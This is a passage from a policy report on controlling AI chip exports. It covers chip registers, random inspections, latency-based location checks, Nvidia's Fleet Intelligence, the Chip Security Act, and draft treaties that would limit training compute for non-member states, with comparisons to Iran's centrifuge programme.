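One American case closely resembles the chip schemes. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in Boston in 2015 to helping send Iran pressure transducers, instruments that measure gas pressure inside a cascade. MKS, an American company, made them, and an employee of its Shanghai subsidiary had helped to obtain licences in the names of false Chinese users. Prosecutors did not accuse MKS. More than a thousand of the transducers reached Iran. The court sentenced Cheng to nine years in prison,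 far more than anyone had received in the chip cases by late 2025.

In 2014 the panel reported that it was detecting fewer attempts to buy forbidden goods. It thought the cause might be the negotiations then under way or better concealment. China remained a gap in the controls. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that tracks weapons procurement, testified that Chinese companies were a continuing source of nuclear and missile goods and accused China of undermining the sanctions on Iran.

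Sanctions did not stop Iran from installing centrifuges. It had one test cascade of 164 in 2006 and about 19,000 installed by July 2015, when it made a deal with six powers. Iran agreed to cut the number to about 6,000, keep its uranium at low enrichment and accept closer inspection. The economic pressure had probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but the deal let it keep an enrichment programme that the UN Security Council had earlier ordered it to suspend. The deal also lifted most UN sanctions and let Iran legally buy nuclear goods with the Council's permission.

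President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions. Inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but in 2019 it began to exceed them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that month, and American bombers then struck three of them.

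The 2015 deal allowed any remaining participant to bring back the old UN sanctions if Iran seriously broke its commitments. Under this mechanism, known as snapback, the sanctions would return 30 days after a participant complained unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia or China could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025. Votes to extend the relief failed, and the sanctions came back on the night of 27 September.

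Iran, Russia and China said that the three European countries had no right to do this and that the sanctions had no legal force. In October they declared that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired. By the end of 2025, the Council's permanent members disagreed about whether UN sanctions on Iran existed. Enforcement is therefore left to the governments that accept the sanctions, which do not include China, the most likely source of parts.

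Blocking foreign parts could still slow Iran in replacing the centrifuges that bombs destroyed. But it cannot take away what engineers learned by building thousands of them, or remove the uranium that Iran enriched before the attacks and that inspectors could not account for at the end of that year.

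## Tracking chips after they are sold

Nobody keeps accounts of AI chips the way members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep accounts of their nuclear material. Because of those accounts, inspectors knew how much enriched uranium to look for in Iran after the 2025 attacks, even though they could not find it. BIS may review a chip sale in advance, and the exporter files a shipping record. If the buyer then resells the chips illegally, he doesn't report it, and the records still list him as the owner.

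Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre reportedly linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped them to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, which suggests that his ministry's own records do not identify them.

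### A register and random inspections

Grunewald and Fist want BIS to require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or changes owners, and they think BIS already has the power to do so. The notices would form a register of serial numbers, owners and locations. A smuggler would not report his own sale, but the chip would stay on the register under his name, and an inspector could ask him to produce it. If the chip turned up in Shanghai, investigators could identify its last registered owner.

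A register also lets inspectors choose which chips to look for, instead of counting the ones an owner shows them. Suppose a share d of the registered chips is missing. Each random check has a probability of 1 − d of landing on a chip that is still there, so n checks find at least one gap with probability

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap.

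| Share missing | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 37 percent | 7 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock. If 5 percent of the chips are missing, 59 checks are enough for a stock of 10,000 or a million. The last row matches the gap between Megaspeed's imports and the chips catalogued at its sites. Jensen Huang has said that Nvidia studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. With a full list of serial numbers, an independent inspector could have tested that claim by asking to see seven chips. The company would have to explain where any missing chip went, although a missing chip would not prove smuggling.

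The formula assumes that the checks are independent. Eight chips in one server usually move together, so an inspector learns little more from testing all eight than from testing one. Inspectors also have to sample from all of an owner's sites, because they can't infer anything about the other sites from a perfect result at one.

It also assumes that an inspector always notices when a chip is missing. If he recognizes a dummy only half the time, d is effectively halved, and he needs 119 checks instead of 59 to find a 5 percent gap. No number of label checks will detect dummies with genuine labels, like those allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

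BIS could feasibly do this kind of sampling, since one visit to a data centre can include dozens of checks. Arriving before a dishonest owner has had time to prepare would be harder, because BIS currently announces its end-use checks in advance.

### Timing a signal

Location verification, a technical test of whether a chip is where its owner says it is, could cover far more chips than inspectors can visit. The usual method is to send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and it has to go there and back, so

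maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A reply after 20 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 2,000 kilometres of the server that sent the message.

A circle of that size around Singapore just reaches the Chinese island of Hainan. A reply within 10 milliseconds halves the radius and rules out mainland China. But Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta are both inside the smaller circle, so the test cannot show which country or building the chip is in.

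The chip is normally much closer than the maximum distance, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius. Timing replies to servers in several cities narrows the area to the overlap between the circles, but even one millisecond of uncertainty covers a distance wider than most cities. This is a particular problem near borders. Hanoi, for example, is only about 150 kilometres from China, a difference of 1.5 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can easily hide.

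A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server that contacted it, but a slow one proves very little. A chip in Malaysia with a poor connection might take 60 milliseconds to reply, which shows only that it is within 6,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes most of China. A sensible rule would let the owner repeat the test or ask for an inspection before anyone treated the chip as smuggled.

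Timing alone also doesn't show which device replied. Any computer in the right building could answer a simple message, including one with no AI chip in it. With cryptographic identity, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, and the testing server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have known beforehand. The chip signs the number with its key. The testing server then checks the signature against a public record of the chip's identity, so a dummy server with a genuine serial-number sticker would fail. If the correct signature comes back within 10 milliseconds, the device that holds the key is within 1,000 kilometres.

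### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers software that does some of this tracking. According to TechInformed, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had built a tool that estimates which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The service, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026.

Nvidia's monitoring service is mainly for maintenance. The owner of a data centre installs a small program on each server. The program reports power use, temperature, workload, errors and software versions to an online dashboard, which groups the servers by site. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the program's source code so customers can see what it collects.

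Fleet Intelligence also checks the identity of chips, daily or on demand. The chip signs measurements of its own configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The dashboard can monitor chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but it cannot confirm their identity this way. Most of the American smuggling cases described earlier involve Hopper chips or the older A100, which Nvidia does not list as supported at all.

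Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, and Jacobs argued in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to stop much smuggling because operators could decline to use it. By early November 2026, Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

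TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no starting date and did not explain how the company would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has announced no penalty for customers who fail to comply. The requirement does not cover resellers or ordinary companies that buy servers for their own use, and smugglers have posed as both.

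It is also unclear how much Nvidia itself can tell about where its chips are. Jacobs wrote that the company could tell if they appeared in forbidden regions, but Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia describes the software as a way for customers to prove their chips' identity and location to BIS, so the system, as described, depends on someone asking for the proof.

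Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia. Even if they were all B200s, they would supply about 250,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, roughly 1 percent of the world total implied by Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. No independent test of the location feature appears to be public. Outsiders can read the code that runs on the customer's servers, but they can't learn from it how often the service reports the wrong country for a chip or how well it resists tampering.

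Even perfect location data would not show who is using a chip, so rented servers would still need checks on the data centre's customers.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would turn some of these voluntary measures into law. Kozlowskyj (2026) says in the summary of *AI Chip Smuggling* that Congress approved it on 26 March 2026, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a committee passed it by voice vote that day.

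The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to send an amended version of the Chip Security Act to the full House, according to the legislative record reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Neither the House nor the Senate had passed it as a separate bill. Its supporters then turned to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cites unnamed people who said that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the act, the last of the leading lawmakers to do so. Congress had not yet released the final text of the defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. If these steps are not finished before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the act's supporters will have to start again.

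The committee's version of the bill requires a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips but lets the Commerce Department choose what kind, so it would do less than many descriptions suggest. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relaying a congressional press release, says that the bill mandates location verification. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and location signals. The department could therefore comply without requiring location signals. It could also recognise companies' existing practices as sufficient and waive some requirements to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's sources say the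 bill has changed very little since the committee's version, and her description of it, "location tracking or inventory monitoring", leaves the same choice open.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises two other parts of the committee's text, the inspections and the deadlines. The inspections would be "periodic", but need not be random or at short notice. She compares them unfavourably with nuclear inspections, and the allegedly staged check in the Super Micro case supports her criticism. The deadlines are also long. The Commerce Department would have a year to require the basic mechanisms, where the original bill allowed 180 days. It would have two years to study stronger ones and up to two more to require them, if it chose to. If the law passed in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030.

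The department may, but need not, keep a record of the location and end user of every advanced chip exported, which would amount to the register described above. This provision could matter more than the choice of technology. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. Without it, inspectors would have no independent list to sample from and would again depend on the owner's records.

The register and the security mechanisms would apply to exports, so the bill would catch a domestic buyer like Hao Global only if manufacturers built those mechanisms into every chip they sold.

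### Backdoors, costs and silent chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions about his account. Foster has an interest in presenting the measures as practical, but Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad supports him. The association may still be right that the technology is untested, and some manufacturers may be unable to match what Nvidia's tool does on its newest chips.

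China objects that such technology could do more than track chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation. When it announced its monitoring software that December, it told CNBC, "There is no kill switch", according to Vietnam Star. It meant that no one, including Nvidia, could use the software to turn a chip off. The committee's version of the bill does not require remote shut-off.

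Reading a chip's location is very different from disabling the chip, but a customer has to trust that later versions of the software will keep to the same limits. Beijing has little reason to trust an American company that must obey American law. Beijing's objection matters more for lawful sales than for smuggling. A Chinese company that buys smuggled servers will not install the software, but one choosing between a licensed Nvidia chip and a Huawei chip might consider the risk of tracking. That would strengthen Huang's argument that American restrictions help Chinese chipmakers.

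Customers in friendly countries may also dislike giving an American company, and through it the American government, a view of their data centres. They also have security reasons to object, because hackers who found a flaw in the monitoring program might be able to get into thousands of servers, even though Nvidia designed the program only to read data. A register of every advanced chip's location would also be valuable to foreign spies.

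Publishing the code and limiting what the program collects reduce these risks but don't remove them. An honest operator in Southeast Asia may still prefer tracking to being refused AI servers. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Proof of where its chips are gives a company a stronger case for an exception than a signed statement alone.

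Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the federal government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, about the price of 43 H100 servers in the Earthmade order. That figure leaves out what manufacturers and data centres would spend on audits, repairs and replies to false alarms, though Fleet Intelligence itself is free.

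Chips already sold are harder to deal with. The committee's text covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. An older chip would therefore come under the rules if its owner lawfully resold it abroad, but smuggled chips already in China would not. Those chips should matter less as more powerful ones replace them, but that will take years, and a laboratory with modest needs can keep using old ones.

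Owners can also disconnect their chips, whether to hide them, to protect sensitive work or because the network has failed. The usual proposal is to make the owner explain why a chip has stopped responding. Grunewald and Fist suggest that, as a condition of import, BIS require regular proof that the chips are not in China. The bill would give companies reasonable time for repairs, then require them to tell BIS if a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is outside forbidden countries. A lost connection would then give inspectors a reason to investigate, but it would not prove smuggling.

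This could produce many leads. If 1 percent of a million registered chips stopped reporting in one month, inspectors would have 10,000 chips to account for, or about 1,250 servers. BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks in all of fiscal 2025. It would have to focus on unusual patterns, such as a site where every chip stops reporting soon after delivery.

Owners also have to face a penalty if their chips fail to report their location. Losing future supplies would matter to a repeat buyer such as Company-1 in the Super Micro case, which allegedly bought servers for two years. If its supplier had required signed location reports from each delivery before sending the next, the scheme might have ended after the first batch. A determined state may be able to defeat such measures, but the smugglers prosecuted so far mostly relied on false papers, relabelled boxes and empty offices.

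## Could an AI agreement deny chips to states outside it?

The Chip Security Act would bind companies that export American chips. A treaty could reach further, because many governments would search for chips, inspect data centres and refuse to supply states that did not join. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation, and notes that they depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet reliable enough. But researchers have worked out possible terms in detail, including some for non-members.

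### Plans for non-members

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit which warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Their agreement would stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead, and would at first be the only members of its executive council.

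The draft limits the total number of operations used to train a model and the number of chips anyone may keep together without monitoring.

| Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the training |
| 10²³ operations | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement |
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban on all training |
| 16 H100e in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared, monitored site |

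DeepSeek's V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would have covered it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

Members would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Non-members would have none of these duties, but members would sell them almost no AI chips or the equipment to make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell them any other chip from the 28-nanometre generation or later. That generation is well over a decade old, so the rule would cover a lot of ordinary electronics.

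Any state that tried to build superintelligence, whether a member or not, would first face trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. If those failed, the draft permits sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military attack. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

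The draft requires the whole executive council to agree to a surprise inspection, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory, much as Russia's veto ended UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations. Non-members would not have agreed to inspections, so the coalition would have to rely on spies, satellites and defectors in those countries.

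In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping chips from a narrower group, terrorists and "small pariah states". They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain rival powers such as China. Sellers would need licences that identify the chips and the recipient, and even trusted buyers would have to report every resale or move. Tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips in data centres, and officials would verify the disposal of old chips. Chips could also shut themselves down after crossing a forbidden border. Offenders would risk fines, prosecution or the loss of future supplies.

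*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, examines how members could check on one another. It covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Three of its six methods are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have developed them much further.

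To deal with states that refuse to join, Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep chips concentrated in cooperative countries. They doubt that any agreement could prevent a given AI capability forever, and think it should aim to delay the capability and buy time to prepare defences. They also point out that good verification could replace some bans on whole countries, because suppliers could sell chips to a state they distrusted if they could check how it used them.

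*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield thinks stronger export controls now would preserve the option of using chip supplies as leverage for that agency later.

### How many chips have to leak

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Suppose a training run achieves 40 percent of that. Then

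time in seconds = total operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4)

so 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days and 10²⁴ in about three. Scher and colleagues give times that are 2.5 times shorter, because they assume 8-bit operations, which are twice as fast, and 50 percent use.

The same formula gives the number of chips needed to reach each limit in one year. The costs use the Earthmade price of $35,000 a chip. The last column compares the number of chips with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China.

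| Operations | H100s for one year | Cost | Share of the smuggling estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 8 | $280,000 | About 0.001 percent |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | $2.8 million | About 0.01 percent |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | $28 million | About 0.1 percent |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | $280 million | About 1 percent |
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | $2.8 billion | About 12 percent |
| 10²⁸ | 800,000 | $28 billion | About 120 percent |

A state could break the draft's main ban within a year using ten smuggled servers. Nothing in the record of chip enforcement suggests that governments could reliably stop so few. To reach 10²⁷ FLOP, a state would need 10,000 servers working together, far more than any smuggler is known to have delivered to one site.

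Breaking the ban would not be a disaster in itself, because training a model with 10²⁴ operations would take a third of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can already download. The draft's limit includes a large safety margin, so how much leakage matters depends on how much training computation makes a model dangerous. If the danger begins near 10²⁷ operations, a great many chips could leak before any non-member came close, but if it begins near 10²⁵, 100 servers would be too many.

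Better training methods also shrink the margin. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A non-member that benefited fully from this would need

8,000 ÷ 3ᵗ

Matching a model that takes 8,000 H100s today would take about 890 after two years and 99 after four. The draft describes sites with 10,000 chips as relatively easy to find and sites with fewer than 100 as likely to be quite difficult, with 1,000 an uncertain case. The same project could therefore become much harder to detect within four years.

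If the trend continued for long enough, even home computers would become dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of ways to enforce such limits, leaves consumer graphics cards for later research. It also considers only technical feasibility, and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

The draft would ban members from research that makes training more efficient. A non-member could continue this research, but it would have few chips for experiments and could no longer copy new results published by members. Its training efficiency would probably improve less than threefold a year. Progress might also come in jumps, since by one estimate the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

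*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a related problem in a US-China pause. If computing power keeps growing while both sides hold back, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, which gives the other less time to respond. Restricting the trailing country's research, or the spread of technology to it, gives the other more time. The same reasoning applies to a non-member. Chip denial doesn't have to be perfect, but it must leave members enough time to notice and act, and it must become stricter as the number of chips grows. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty would let its council cap annual chip production.

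A non-member could also start from existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each and had published the weights of many of them. One server with eight H100s could reach the draft's limit on further training of such models in about a year. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored even in member states, could reach it in six months.

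Secrecy about newer models might provide a second barrier. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that automating the banned research would usually take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. A non-member with smuggled chips would still have to steal the weights, unless somebody had released them.

### Chips and centrifuges

Some people argue that chips are easier to deny than centrifuges because so few companies can make chips. Others reply that millions of chips are already in use and that China makes its own. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* accepts that supply is highly concentrated but objects that even tight controls have struggled in practice. Which argument matters more depends on the state and on the size of the cluster it wants.

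AI chips are much easier to deny to a state than centrifuge parts because so few factories can make them. A. Q. Khan's network found suppliers in 13 countries, and many of those suppliers made ordinary industrial parts. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors at about 90 percent and think that only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies also dominate the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could watch a handful of factories continuously, which was never possible with all the workshops that could make a centrifuge casing.

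Denial is also easier because few states could build the chips at home, though China is the important exception. Neither Iran nor North Korea could build an H100, even if Kemp is right that almost any country can now build a basic centrifuge.

Wear also makes denial more effective, because AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years and a state cut off from new ones would gradually fall behind. Enrichment plants, by contrast, can run for decades, and enriched uranium keeps almost indefinitely. Denial still has to work before the state finishes training a model, because it could then copy the weights as often as it liked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the release of weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

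On balance, the numbers needed make chips harder to deny than centrifuges. Both a bomb program and a large AI project need thousands of items. By Albright and Hinderstein's figures, about 2,000 of Pakistan's first-model centrifuges could make enough uranium for one bomb a year, while 10²⁶ operations would take 8,000 H100s. But an AI server arrives complete, whereas Libya never got the rotors for its large centrifuge order. The computing needed for a given AI capability also falls by two-thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not.

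Power use and cooling reveal only large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need seven megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the heat and electrical substations of sites that size, so a big chip cluster is easier to find than a centrifuge plant, which needs little power. A hundred chips need only 70 kilowatts, which an ordinary factory could hide. Chips are also harder to detect at a border than nuclear material because they are not radioactive, and they leave no traces like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran.

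Civilian demand makes denying chips to a state much harder. Enriched uranium has few civilian customers, mainly power companies, whereas businesses of almost every kind use AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had AI chips equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. If 1 percent of that capacity disappeared, it could perform almost 28 training runs a year of 10²⁶ operations each. An embargo would also deprive a country's hospitals and banks of chips, which would make the embargo unpopular with neutral governments. The draft AI agreement lets members keep using chips under supervision, much as the nuclear treaty allows peaceful nuclear energy.

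The biggest difference is that chips can be used from abroad, which also makes denial harder. A country that pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium still needs the uranium shipped back, while a country that rents chips can download the finished model. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence only above about 760 H100s per data centre. That many chips could perform almost 10²⁵ operations in a year, nearly ten times the limit in the draft.

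The draft would let non-members keep renting chips in member states, because inspectors there would monitor how the chips were used. If that proved too risky, members could ban these rentals or even bar non-members from using finished models. A ban by nationality would be awkward to apply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a company that could not restrict access by nationality at short notice, especially for foreigners working legally in the United States, so it switched the affected models off for everyone.

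### With China inside or outside

Today's controls mainly target China, but the draft treaty needs China as a founding member. If China joined, dealing in unregistered servers would break Chinese law, and Chinese police could raid the dealers whom American agents cannot reach. The Chinese government would also have its own reason to stop brokers in China who buy for North Korea. The remaining non-members would probably have few chips and no means of making more.

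Even those states could be hard to contain. If the nearly 8,900 AI chips that reportedly reached Russia through India were all as fast as H100s, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 325 days. One unnoticed chain of sales could therefore supply enough chips for a computation of that size, though Russia would still need the staff and network equipment to run them as one cluster.

If China stayed out, no embargo could hold it to limits like these. ChinaTalk estimated that China's stock of computing power included Chinese-made chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s. Running for a year at 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 10²⁸ operations, or 10,000 times the threshold for the draft's ban, without any smuggled servers. In practice, many companies own these chips, and Huawei still depends on foreign memory to make more. Denying China chips could therefore keep it well behind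 the United States in total computing power, which matters in a race, but could not enforce a ban on dangerous training.

China could also sell its chips to other non-members, as its traders now sell Russia goods that Western companies won't sell it. The draft's last resort against a state that builds superintelligence is force, but few governments would risk war with a nuclear power over a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that risk more openly. They think rival powers can already sabotage each other's projects and that knowing this will restrain them. Their strategy doesn't need a treaty with China, but each side must judge correctly what the other will tolerate.

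Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they would probably have a couple of years before another state caught up.

China's absence would matter, and so would that of Taiwan, the Netherlands or Japan. Taiwan makes most of the chips but cannot easily sign a treaty that China is leading. There is a precedent in nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA although it is not a party to the nuclear treaty. The Netherlands and Japan supply essential equipment and materials. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that Washington's changing chip policy disrupts planning in all three places and that allies need a consistent position to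 follow.

Under the draft, these suppliers would lose sales to non-members, and none of them would have a seat on the council at first. Every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need the council's consensus. ASML might therefore need Beijing's consent to deliver a lithography machine to TSMC. Washington could likewise block a delivery to China, so China could join the agreement and still face one of the restrictions it most resents.

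There is little sign that the two governments want such a bargain. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, recommends that talks between them remain a modest exchange of technical practices and exclude export controls. That may be the best way to keep the talks going, but it would rule out a joint policy on who gets chips. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their own agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and sharing the locations of data centres.

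### Whether denial creates new chipmakers

Jensen Huang objects that the American controls push China to make its own chips, and the same objection would apply to a treaty. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, presents both sides of this argument about China. The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that the controls will work in the long run, because China will probably have its own advanced chips by the time the most important advances in AI arrive, if those take ten years or more. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert stresses that in the nearer term, controls that work mean China can run much less AI.

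These views concern different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. An agreement meant to last five years could gain more than it lost by denying chips to states outside it. An agreement meant to last for decades, like the draft, would have to keep working after new chipmakers emerged, so it would depend much more on persuading them to join.

China is trying to become self-sufficient, though not only because of the controls. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, one senior official, Ding, leads both the body that oversees science policy and a group that directs research money to "bottleneck technologies" in semiconductors. A national network launched in 2022 aims to pool computing power across the country, with a target of more than 300 exaflops (3 × 10²⁰ operations a second) by 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, the target matches the computing power of about 300,000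 H100s. The network began in the same year as America's first general chip controls, so it is hard to tell how much of the effort is a response to them.

The objection is much weaker for smaller states. Iran was motivated enough to build centrifuges, and did so in 19 years using purchased designs. However motivated it was, it could not build a factory like TSMC's in that time, because it would also have to replace ASML and the memory makers. An embargo would be more likely to push such a state to smuggle chips, rent them under false names or buy them from China.

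Under the draft, these states could instead join the agreement, which would normally let them buy chips. That would appeal to a government that wants AI for its hospitals or its economy. A government that wants what the agreement forbids would gain nothing by joining honestly, but it might join to stock up on chips and then leave. Scher and colleagues mention possible safeguards, such as placing important data centres in third countries or fitting large clusters with switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. Beijing would have to agree to such switches, even though it objected when it merely suspected a backdoor in the H20.
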